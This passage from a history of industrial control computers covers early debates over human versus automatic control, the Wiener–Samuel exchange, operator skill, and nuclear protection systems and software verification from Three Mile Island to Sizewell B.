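Freilich's reply also covers only a computer that stops. Phister distinguished a complete failure, such as the loss of the power supply, from a "small, hard-to-detect fault" such as the failure of a single resistor, and he wanted installers to make sure that neither could create a hazard. Suppose a bad resistor makes the computer misread the product analysis and raise the reactor's set point from 183 °C to 187 °C. The controller then heats the reactor to 187 °C, because it does not check whether the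 set point is right. In operating-guide mode, the operator would see "187 °C" on the display before anything changed, and she might question it if she still had a sense of what the temperature should be. Freilich's reply therefore answers the fear of a shutdown, but not the argument about human judgement.

### Missing and mistaken models

Even a computer that works perfectly makes bad decisions if its model of the process is wrong. Phister's engineers built models in two ways, and he was frank about the faults of both. In the theoretical approach, they wrote differential equations for the chemical reactions and solved them for the specific equipment. Side reactions often interfered, sometimes among minor components that were not supposed to be in the feed. As a result, the equations usually gave only a rough idea of how the feed and the flows affected the product.

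In the statistical approach, engineers took readings from log sheets or a pilot plant and fitted an equation to them. The readings were typically incomplete, because staff measured some important quantities only occasionally and did not measure factors they didn't know mattered. Suppose a reactor's yield depends on an unmeasured trace of sulphur in the feed. If the operators happened to run at 183 °C when the feed was clean and at 180 °C when it was dirty, the fitted equation will attribute the improvement to the temperature instead of the feed, and the computer will recommend 183 °C for every batch.

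Product quality was especially hard to measure. Where no instrument could measure it, Phister suggested sending samples to the laboratory every hour, every shift or even once a day, entering the results on punched cards, and letting the computer extrapolate between samples. Instruments that analysed the product tended to drift, so the computer would have to feed them a sample of known composition from time to time and correct for the difference.

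Phister argued that inexact equations were good enough if they did better than an operator who worked from a "limited, qualitative understanding" of the process. Even a rough equation could beat an operator's good judgement, because the computer applied it all day and the operator applied judgement only occasionally. He was selling computers, but the results at Luling fit his argument. Freilich, whose company also made computers, reported that process engineers no longer saw lack of knowledge as a major obstacle. They generally agreed that they had the knowledge or could get it, and companies were planning many new installations partly to collect it.

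The first control computers looked for the best settings for a plant that was running steadily. In the early 1960s engineers were too confident about the next step, dynamic optimisation, in which the computer would steer the plant along the most profitable path while it started up, shut down or recovered from a disturbance. Bennett says they quickly found that their models of the plants were not accurate enough and that it was difficult to write down a formula for good performance. Even an accurate model would have led to a controller as complex as the process itself, which the available computers could not have handled. In 1964 Williams, who had judged direct digital control feasible, forecast that chemical plants would not have dynamic optimisation before 1972.

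The mathematics had come from work on missiles and spacecraft, for which engineers had accurate mechanical models and very precise instruments, but they had neither for chemical plants. Howard Rosenbrock, a control theorist who worked on industrial processes, complained in 1977 that his colleagues had tried to turn engineering problems into mathematical ones. Distrust of the models was therefore justified during start-ups and upsets, when a plant is most likely to need an operator, but less justified during steady running.

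Operators had some of the missing knowledge but could not always put it into words. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964) quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on a similar problem. They wrote that people often recognise a pattern without knowing what they based the choice on, but a researcher who wants a machine to do the same has to specify it. Engineers who wanted to program an operator's judgement faced the same difficulty.

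Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, tried to uncover this knowledge by having people talk while they worked. Her study, *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, appeared in 1974 in *The Human Operator in Process Control*, edited by Edwards and Lees. Experienced operators and university students controlled a simulated melting shop, where several electric steelmaking furnaces shared a limited supply of power. A computer ran the simulation and logged the displays and control settings once a minute.

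When a furnace was about to enter a new stage, the person in charge had to predict the effect on total power use, and needed to act only if that effect was unacceptable. The furnaces differed in size and design, and some stages were easier to time than others. The power could be set only to 0, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what a stage required, and cutting it spoiled the steel in some stages but not in others.

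Suppose one furnace needs 40 megawatts and another 30, and the limit is 60. Cutting the first furnace to 75 per cent saves 10 megawatts and just meets the limit. If the first furnace is in a stage where a cut would damage the steel, the operator has to cut the second instead. Cutting it to 75 per cent would save only 7.5 megawatts, so she has to cut it to 50 per cent, which saves 15. If she expects the first furnace to finish its stage in a minute or two, she may do better to wait. A computer can easily do this arithmetic, but it is harder to program it to estimate when the stage will end, and the operator needs that estimate to decide whether to act at all.

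### Sun Oil's objection

The economic doubts applied even to computers that worked and had accurate models. Freilich thought a company should ask, among other things, whether it would gain more by spending the money on something other than a computer, such as better process equipment. A plant short of compressor capacity, for instance, might do better to buy another compressor.

Sun Oil, the most sceptical user in Freilich's survey, was reviewing all its manufacturing operations. It regarded better control as one part of that review and computers as a small part of better control. Its engineers would first arrange to measure the important variables, then find mathematical expressions for the most economical operating conditions, and finally find a way to maintain those conditions. Only the last step could require a permanently connected computer, and Sun Oil thought that extremely simple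 mechanisms would often be enough.

The company did want computers for its experiments on a distillation tower. The tower separated two forms of butane, a light hydrocarbon, and had instruments to analyse the feed and both products. The engineers planned to run it under different conditions to learn how it behaved, then connect a Litton computer to the controllers' set points, and later try Westinghouse's Opcon. In a second project, on a catalytic cracking unit, Sun Oil and the computer maker Genesys planned to use a flexible computer to find out which functions were useful, then replace it with a cheaper one that had a fixed program.

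Part of this reasoning depended on the 1959 price of computers, which later fell. According to Bennett, the Digital Equipment Corporation offered its first computer, the PDP-1, for $120,000 that year. Its PDP-8 of 1965 originally sold for $18,000, and the company sold more than 50,000 systems. These prices leave out the instruments and engineering that made up much of Phister's $200,000 to $300,000, so they do not show how much cheaper a complete control system became. But the lower prices removed the reason for moving one expensive computer from process to process. A general-purpose computer also needed only a new program to use a new method of control, whereas a set of separate controllers needed rewiring.

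Sun Oil's first two steps held up better. Companies still needed the measurements and the equations even when computers were cheap, and a company that bought the computer first was likely to end up with an expensive data logger.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was known for *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in living things and machines. In a lecture in December 1959, he argued that people could lose effective control of a machine simply by being slower than it, a concern that better hardware would not remove. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

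Wiener argued that machines act much faster than people within their limited range. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has acted, when their criticism can no longer prevent harm. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if his brakes work. Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines must develop as fast as their performance if we are to avoid disaster.

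Wiener thought that programs able to learn would make this harder. IBM had a checkers (draughts) program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the value of a piece. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He believed such methods left the designer and the operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine took to reach its conclusions.

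The ability to switch a machine off would help only if someone knew when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It might make so many unsaleable bottles that the owner went bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener reasoned that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

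Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Wiener had opened his article by rejecting almost the same statement, which he considered a popular reason for ignoring the danger.

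Samuel was right that a computer does not acquire purposes of its own from nowhere, and this weakens Wiener's warnings that machines might come to dominate people as a clever slave dominates his master. But it does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which runs exactly as programmed and bankrupts its owner because he discovers the problem too late. Samuel also made an exception for malfunctions, which was a large one for plant engineers because the computers they could afford broke down regularly.

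Wiener described a condition under which supervision fails, but he did not show that industrial plants met it. Most plants in 1960 were slow. Freilich put the response times that mattered for choosing set points at minutes and hours, and the computers in Phister's systems took new readings at intervals of two minutes to an hour. If the computer raised the reactor from 180 °C to 183 °C, the operator would have time to notice the temperature rising and cancel the change.

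She would find it much harder to tell whether 183 °C was the better choice. She could not check the result by doing the calculations herself, because companies bought these computers to do calculations that people could not finish in time to use the results. If the model was wrong, the loss might first show up in the accounts a month later. The company would then be in much the same position as the owner of the bottle factory, getting the information too late for the machine's speed to matter much.

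Wiener did not want people to give up such machines. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said that some people, misled by the word "machine", had lost sight of what machines could and could not do. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an early paper of Wiener's, still judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He offered no evidence from factories, but he did say that automatic factories had been slow to arrive because Wiener and most other people in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world.

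### Who answers for a mistake

In operating-guide mode, the operator is fairly clearly responsible for a bad set point, having read the advice and turned the dial. In closed-loop mode, several people share the decision. Samuel held that the intentions are the programmer's, which suggests that the programmer should answer for the result, but a plant's program was rarely one person's work. Under Phister's plan, engineers from the supplier and the customer derived the equations together, using readings that the plant's staff had taken. If the reactor overheated at 187 °C, the fault might lie with the equations, the readings, a resistor, the manager who approved the connection or the operator who did not cancel the change.

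There is little evidence that this uncertainty kept particular plants in operating-guide mode, but experience did not remove it. In *Human in the loop*, Pretlove and Skourup (2007) thought it highly unlikely that the public would accept high-risk systems without people taking overall responsibility. They worked for ABB, which sells control systems and so had no obvious interest in discouraging automation. They gave the example of airliners, which can take off and land without the pilot's help, though few people would fly without a pilot on board. They cited no survey, and passengers may want a pilot as much for the pilot's skill as to have someone responsible. Still, the example suggests why a company might keep someone in charge of a process that could run by itself.

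### Skill and standing

Early designers of automatic plants often wanted fewer people in them. Pretlove and Skourup say these designers regarded the operator as the weakest link, tried to remove him entirely, and, when that failed, gave him the tasks they had been unable to automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also writes that designers might consider the operator unreliable and inefficient.

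Operators stood to lose skills they had worked to acquire. Bainbridge summarised several studies from the Edwards and Lees collection that compared how experienced and inexperienced operators moved a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshot and then overcorrected, so the process swung around the target. Operators take a long time to learn how far to turn a control and when to turn it back, and they lose this skill if they stop practising. Skill also gave operators status, and Bainbridge noted that those whose work had been reduced to monitoring held out for high pay as the last sign of a status the job no longer supported.

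The steel industry shows what could happen when operators went along with a computer they did not understand. Steelmakers adopted control computers early. Aylen estimates in *Megabytes for metals* that they had almost a fifth of the world's process control computers by the mid-1960s, although some adopted them much faster than others. Hoogovens, a Dutch steel company, relied on intuition to control its processes before the Second World War. According to *A history of real-time industrial process control in the Dutch steel-making industry*, it then used special slide rules and analogue computers before buying digital ones.

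In 1976 a team of human-factors specialists studied the company's computer-controlled hot strip mill, where rollers press hot steel slabs into long, thin sheet. According to a later account by Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence, the team found that the operators did not fully understand how the control programs worked. They had become so unsure of their own role that they sometimes left their control cabins unattended. They tended to intervene late, once something was plainly going wrong. In Michie's account, output fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

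If that is right, the computer had made the mill less productive, partly because the operators were uneasy. The evidence is limited, since Michie was retelling other people's fieldwork to support his own view that programs should work in ways people can follow, and two steel mills can differ in output for many reasons besides their controls. But the operators he describes were able to intervene and did not understand enough to do so in time, which is close to what Wiener had feared in 1960.

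Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, observed and interviewed workers at several American pulp and paper mills that were moving to computer control. She published the results in her 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. The operators had learned to judge the process by touch, smell and sound. One used to listen to his boiler and look at the colour of the fire in its furnace. After the change he had only numbers on a screen, and he told Zuboff he was scared of the boiler and wanted to be closer to it.

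Zuboff concluded that the operators now needed a different kind of skill, which she called "intellective", to reason from data about a process they could no longer see or feel. Some learned it and came to understand the whole mill better. She found that this could unsettle managers, whose authority rested partly on knowing things the operators did not. A mill could therefore use the same computer to make its operators more knowledgeable or to leave them watching a screen, depending on how much knowledge its managers were willing to share. Interviews like these are good evidence of what operators felt and how they explained it, but they cannot show how often a mill ran worse as a result.

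### Jobs and unions

American unions saw automation mainly as a threat to jobs. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, doubted that Americans were ready to use so much leisure well. He pressed instead for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines. As factory jobs kept disappearing, he increasingly emphasized retraining and federal aid to distressed areas. In Britain, where employers were short of workers, a 1956 report to the government had recommended automation to keep the economy growing.

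These demands concerned hours, pay and retraining. They had little to do with whether a refinery's computer should recommend a temperature or set it, since the refinery needed an operator on shift in either case. A Labor Department study from the 1960s, described in The New York Review of Books, found that only 14 of 36 large industries could possibly use computers to control production in the following decade. Eight of those 14, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised and so had fewer jobs left to lose.

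A control computer could still eliminate a job. The American company International Paper had to add an operator at a paper mill whenever the computer was down, so the mill ran with one fewer while the computer worked. But suppliers such as Phister's company justified their systems mainly by higher yields and lower costs, and saving one post per shift would have persuaded few managers to spend $300,000. The fear of losing jobs had some basis in these plants, though less than in car factories. There is no clear case of a union keeping a computer in operating-guide mode.

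### International Paper: from turning knobs to no manual controls

Engineers at International Paper faced most of these worries within about twenty years. William Richardson joined the company's process control group in 1975 and later wrote down what he remembered. The group had begun in the early 1960s as a joint venture with IBM at a mill in Georgetown, South Carolina, that made the stock for IBM's punched cards. It later installed IBM 1800 computers in many of the company's mills to change the set points of separate controllers.

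In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, Richardson recalls being "a bit spooked" when he first entered such a control room and saw the knobs on the controllers turning by themselves, even though he was an electrical engineer and knew what was moving them. He also remembers that the mills often ran their processes manually despite having the computer, and that the 1800 ended up as little more than a data-gathering device.

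He does not explain why the operators switched it off, and they may not have done so out of fear. Pretlove and Skourup report that as late as 2007, plants sometimes ran well over half their control loops by hand because the controllers were too complicated to tune. An operator who takes over a badly tuned loop is making a sensible judgement about that loop.

Operators had good reason to distrust the group's next computer, the General Automation SPC-12. This minicomputer did direct digital control, but its makers had designed it for offices and laboratories. The mills' heavy machinery shook its circuit boards loose, and traces of chemicals in the air corroded its connectors and wiring. When it failed at the mill in Panama City, Florida, an engineer had to drive about four hours from Mobile, Alabama, with a carload of spare parts, then reload the program from paper tape, which took a very long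 time and did not always work. Every mill with an SPC-12 therefore kept its manual or conventional controls as backup.

A better computer changed their position. The group chose the ROLM 1602, a much more expensive machine built to military specifications, with its circuit boards sealed inside a heavy steel chassis to keep out mill air. The chassis got so hot that mill workers dried their wet gloves on it. At first the ROLMs only replaced conventional controllers, and operators could switch a loop to manual as easily as before. At the mill in Natchez, Mississippi, the group also tried having one computer take over some of another's work.

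When International Paper expanded its mill at Texarkana, Texas, in 1976, a manager named Jim Chappelle asked for a second computer that could do everything the first one did and take over automatically without disturbing the process. The computers would run 16 digesters, large pressure cookers that turn wood chips into pulp. The engineers loaded identical programs into two ROLM computers and had each send its status to the other. A separate device controlled which computer operated the valves, because conflicting commands from the two would have been dangerous. The engineers estimated that a handover had to take less than a quarter of a second, so Richardson made the program that managed it run every 20 milliseconds.

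In 1981 the company opened a mill at Mansfield, Louisiana, that had no manual controls. "Either the computers ran or the mill shut down," Richardson writes. He believes it was the world's first fully computer-controlled paper mill, though he helped to build it and the claim is hard to check. IBM had achieved the same kind of reliability in the 1950s with paired computers that only an air force could afford.

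The second computer protected the mill against a broken circuit board. It gave less protection against a programming error, because both computers ran the same program. They also shared the mill's instruments, so a stuck temperature sensor would have misled both, and an operator would have had to notice the fault.

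## 1979 to the 1990s: nuclear accidents and who decides in an emergency

A fault shared by both computers could defeat the pair at the Mansfield mill. In a nuclear power station, a shared fault would be disastrous if it stopped the reactor from shutting down. Designers therefore gave reactors protection systems that had several sensors for each important quantity and could act without an operator's approval. Operators could still interfere with these systems, and accidents in 1979 and 1986 showed how dangerous that could be. In the 1980s, companies in Canada and Britain wanted software to decide when to shut a reactor down, and regulators hesitated much as plant managers had twenty years earlier.

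### How a protection system votes

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says a safety system includes everything that detects a fault, decides what to do and acts on it, along with any supporting services, such as calibration, whose failure could stop the system working. According to EDF Energy, the protection system in the UK EPR, a modern reactor design, measures quantities such as thermal power, temperature and coolant pressure. It can then start equipment such as the pumps that inject emergency cooling water.

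The system decides by a simple count of how many readings have reached a fixed limit. Suppose the steam-heated reactor from earlier has four temperature sensors, each with its own electronics, and the protection system shuts the plant down ("trips" it) when at least two of the four read 195 °C or more.

| Situation | Sensor A | Sensors B, C and D | Votes to trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor normal, A reads falsely high | 240 °C | 183 °C | 1 | Keeps running |
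| Reactor too hot, A stuck at an old reading | 172 °C | 196 °C | 3 | Trips |
| Reactor too hot, A sends nothing | None | 196 °C | 3 or 4 | Trips |

When a protection system needs two of four sensors to agree before it trips the reactor, its designers must choose how to count a missing signal. If it counts as a vote to trip, the reactor keeps running under normal conditions, but one more high reading will shut it down. If the system ignores the dead sensor, two of the other three must agree. In neither case does the missing signal alone determine whether the reactor trips. After the voting stage, however, losing a signal usually causes a shutdown. According to ONR, the final link in a typical protection system needs constant stimulation and goes to a safe state without it, so a cut wire there would trip the reactor.

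With a single sensor, a false reading could shut down the plant and a stuck sensor could leave it unprotected. Two sensors don't solve both problems. If either can trip the plant, there are more false shutdowns, and if both must agree, one stuck sensor disables the protection. Three sensors can handle one fault if any two can trip the plant, but technicians regularly have to take a sensor out of service to test it. With four, they can test one and still have a two-out-of-three vote among the rest.

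If each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to respond when the reactor overheats, the system fails only when at least three of the four do so:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about four failures in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs protection. If each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of reading falsely high at a given moment, the chance that at least two do is about 6 in 10,000. Both figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If a technician sets all four incorrectly, or all four use a program with the same error, they can fail together and the vote will not help.

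### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, the emergency cooling started automatically and the operators cut it back. The President's Commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the events almost second by second.

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. As the reactor's water heated, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 per cent as much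 heat as before, so the core continued to need cooling water.

The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed. About two minutes in, with the pressure falling, two large emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute.

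The operators judged how full the system was from the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level on the instrument rose even as the reactor lost water.

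In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve and a drain line that the operators were also using, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The automatic flow was three times that rate, while the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss.

There were other signs of the leak. A procedure stated that a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the relief valve's drain pipe meant the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285 °F. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor was used to seeing readings close to 200 °F. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Another operator, Craig Faust, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The control-room computer printed the alarms, but the printer fell behind, so the operators could not rely on it for the latest information.

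At 6:22 a.m., someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, which had lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, but the operators did not restore the full emergency flow for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water, and parts of it probably reached 3,500 °F (1,900 °C) or more.

The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency cooling. The crude automatic rule of adding water when the pressure fell was correct, but the operators overrode it because of a more complicated, mistaken explanation of what was happening. This is strong evidence against letting people override protection in the first minutes of an accident.

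The same accident also shows why a plant needs people who can intervene when automatic equipment does not deal with a fault. The emergency pumps had started automatically, but closed valves were blocking the water supply to the steam generators. Eight minutes in, an operator, Faust, found the valves closed and opened them. A person also had to close the backup valve that finally stopped the leak.

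The operators cut the flow for a reason they had learned in training. The commission considered that training partly responsible for the accident, and found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which unfold differently from a small leak. With better training, the operators might have made better use of their power to override.

### Chernobyl and the reactivity margin, 1986

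At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the protection system did not cover one of the most important safety limits. A computer calculated how close the reactor was to this limit, and the operators were expected to keep the reactor within it.

The limit concerned the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Reactivity is the tendency of the reaction to grow or die away. The operating reactivity margin was the extra reactivity the reactor would gain if the operators withdrew all the rods, expressed as a number of standard rods. About 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 metres into the 7-metre core, gave a margin of about 30, and the lower limit was 15.

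A small margin meant that most of the rods were at the top, where they could not slow the reaction quickly. The rods also had a serious design fault. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, a column of water sat beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. A small margin also made the reactor more sensitive to steam, because in this design the reaction sped up as water turned to steam.

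*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reproduces a Soviet commission's figures for how an emergency shutdown would affect reactivity at different margins. With a margin of 30 rods, the shutdown would sharply reduce reactivity. With 15, the reduction would be fairly small in the first six seconds, and with 7, reactivity would increase for the first eight seconds.

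The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk. It took readings from about 4,000 points and needed 10 to 15 minutes to go through them all, so its advice could be a quarter of an hour old. It was there to help operators keep the power evenly spread through the core, and they thought the margin served the same purpose. A low margin set off no alarm and could not trigger a shutdown. In the terms used for plant computers, the computer handled this safety limit in operating-guide mode, meaning it only advised the operators.

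In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could still supply electricity to the plant's pumps. They had trouble controlling the power and withdrew most of the control rods. Nuclear Engineering International reports one later calculation that the margin was down to eight rods at 1:22:30 a.m. The operators could not have known this because the computer was too slow. In the following minutes the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisory group could not establish what started the surge, but thought that inserting the emergency rods was probably decisive.

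Even the earlier figures were disputed. The IAEA group accepted reports that the margin had already been below the limit for several hours on 25 April. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the computer recorded a minimum of 13.2 rods that day but left out 12 automatic control rods that were partly in the core. If he was right, the true margin may have been higher.

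The group's first report, in 1986, relied on a Soviet account that put almost all the blame on the operators. In its 1992 report, the group withdrew some of these accusations and reinterpreted others.

| What the operators were accused of in 1986 | What the group concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, against the rules | No rule forbade this, although one should have |
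| Switching off the emergency cooling, against the rules | The chief engineer could approve this and had done so; leaving it off for about 11 hours was poor practice but did not affect the accident |
| Blocking a turbine trip that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Running with too small a reactivity margin | They did, but they did not know how dangerous it was and had no convenient way to read the margin |

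The new report put more blame on the reactor's design and on the Soviet organisations responsible for it. Tests at another plant in 1983 had revealed the fault in the rods, which the designers had promised to correct but had not. The 1986 Soviet account had proposed longer and more numerous rods and better automatic shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But Soviet experts did not acknowledge until 1987 that inserting the rods could speed up the reaction.

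The group still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", especially their decision to change the test on the spot. They had planned to run it at 700 megawatts but started it at 200, knowing the reactor was not in the intended condition.

To prevent the accident, an automatic trip on the margin would have had to act early, since at seven or eight rods a shutdown could itself be dangerous. It would also have needed a much faster calculation of the margin. After the accident, Soviet engineers proposed displaying the margin on the control board and adding an instrument that would shut the reactor down when the margin reached a set value. The group heard that Soviet plants had also replaced the faulty rods and fitted a new emergency system that acted within 2.5 seconds. Operators now needed two keys to bypass the protection system, which they could previously do by connecting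 wires between terminals.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear designers often follow a rule that the plant must stay safe without needing operator action for a set period, commonly 30 minutes, after something goes wrong. Under the British version, given in ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, the safety systems should keep the plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the first indication that it needs protection, without relying on an operator to start, moderate or disable them.

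The guidance is for inspectors assessing the design of nuclear facilities in Britain. It limits what a company may count on when it argues that a plant is safe. It does not forbid operators to act in the first half hour, and it covers actions they may take then. After that, a company can more reasonably count on people to work out what has happened and to deal with faults that the automatic systems cannot.

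Chernobyl's design would have failed such a test. The IAEA group found that preventing a power surge there depended on quick action by the operators, which it called unacceptable. It is less obvious whether Three Mile Island would have failed, because its emergency cooling started by itself and would have protected the core if the operators had left it running. A plant could therefore meet the rule and still let operators shut off the protection within five minutes. To prevent that, designers would also have to restrict the override or give operators better information about when to use it.

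### Darlington: proving that a program is right

Protection systems at older plants made decisions with relays and other fixed circuits, which engineers could inspect part by part. In 1982, Ontario Hydro, the Canadian province's electricity company, chose to have computers alone make these decisions at its new Darlington station. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, agreed.

Darlington had two independent shutdown systems, either of which could stop the reactor. Kelly writes in *Parnas Tables* that the company designed them differently to reduce the risk that both would contain the same mistake. The software came to about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN code and 13,000 of Pascal. By 1987 the regulator had concerns about the software. As Wassyng explains, the regulator then had to decide whether to license systems that the company had already written and tested. It asked David Parnas, a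 Canadian software engineer, for advice.

Parnas concluded that the requirements documents were not detailed enough, although the testing was surprisingly thorough. He recommended a procedure that Lawford (2015), in *Qualification of PVS for systematic design verification*, sets out in three steps:

1. Using the requirements and the knowledge of experts, engineers write tables that state exactly what each part of the program should do.
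2. They make a second set of tables from the program itself, showing what it actually does.
3. An independent team tries to prove by hand that the two sets are equivalent.

A table for one temperature sensor in the chemical reactor could look like this:

| Temperature | Sensor's vote |
|---|---|
| 195 °C or above | Trip |
| Above 190 °C but below 195 °C | Same as the previous vote |
| 190 °C or below | Do not trip |

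The middle row stops the vote from switching back and forth when the temperature hovers around the limit. If the programmer wrote "above 195 °C" where the table has "195 °C or above", tests at 194 °C and 196 °C would not reveal the mistake, but the reviewers would see it when they compared the tables, which would differ at exactly 195 °C. They can also check that the rows cover every possible temperature and do not overlap.

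Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, argued that this kind of systematic comparison made it possible to use software in many safety-critical systems. Darlington came into service in 1990. Asmis later wrote that, before approving such software, regulators want to see evidence that it meets its requirements and does nothing unsafe, based on testing, systematic inspection, standard processes and qualified people.

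Checking software after it is written is awkward, because reviewers have to reconstruct intentions that the programmers never wrote down. In the 1990s, engineers redesigned the software for both shutdown systems and built mathematical checks into the work from the start. Lawford and Wassyng, in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, describe how the requirements and the design were both written as tables, and the design was then verified against the requirements.

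A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is correct. At Chernobyl, even software that met its specification perfectly would not have shut the reactor down for a low reactivity margin if the designers had not included that limit in the specification.

### Sizewell B: a second system without a computer

Britain took a different precaution at Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk. The energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that it would have two protection systems (Hansard, 1989). The primary system would use computers and protect against all faults, while the secondary would cover the more likely faults without computers. Each would have four channels and a two-out-of-four vote.

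If the four channels of the primary system share a programming error, they could all fail at once. In the earlier example, four independent sensors that each failed once in 100 demands gave a combined failure rate of four in a million demands. If their shared program failed once in 10,000 demands, it would be 25 times as likely as the sensors to disable the protection. A fifth channel with the same program would make almost no difference, but a different kind of system might still work if the program failed.

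The argument about the software continued despite the secondary system. In October 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the government said the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operating company, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate had published its requirements.

Nuclear Electric extensively reviewed the software, which came from the American company Westinghouse. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, describes one part of this work. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example by working out mathematically what each section does to its data. As at Darlington, the analysts were checking a program that someone else had already written. Engineers at Nuclear Electric also developed a way to show that the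 instructions stored in the computer's memory chips matched the program the analysts had studied, because the plant could otherwise have run a different program from the one they approved.

Sizewell B was still operating when ONR (2025) assessed its latest periodic safety review. ONR found the review adequate in 12 of 15 areas, including all the engineering assessments, but identified shortfalls in how the company had reviewed parts of the safety case. These findings are reassuring about the plant as a whole, but provide little evidence of how often the protection software would fail.

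### What testing can show

Regulators wanted all this analysis because tests cannot easily show that software is extremely reliable. Suppose a protection program fails once in every 1/p demands on average. The chance that it will pass n realistic, independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. Many worse programs would also have a reasonable chance of passing. To be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the testers need about 46,000 tests without a failure. At 10 minutes each, these would take about 320 days of continuous testing. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, about 4,600 tests would be enough.

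If a program fails a test and the programmers correct the error, the earlier tests may no longer apply to the corrected program, and the testers may have to start again. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, including how readings change over time. A reactor may never have had some of the emergencies that matter most, so nobody knows exactly what its sensors would show.

British guidance treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best figure anyone can justify for a computer-based safety system with current techniques, but it usually limits claims to around one failure in ten. To claim anything better, a company has to satisfy ESS.27, a principle on software reproduced in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems*. Other industries have since adopted numerical targets for their own protection systems.

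For even lower failure rates, testing soon becomes impossible. Some aircraft systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take more than 500,000 years of testing on one machine. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined other ways to support such claims, including forecasting reliability from the rate at which programmers found and fixed errors, modelling how the parts of a system fail, and relying on good engineering practice. Combining such evidence allowed stronger claims, but they still fell well short of the reliability required.

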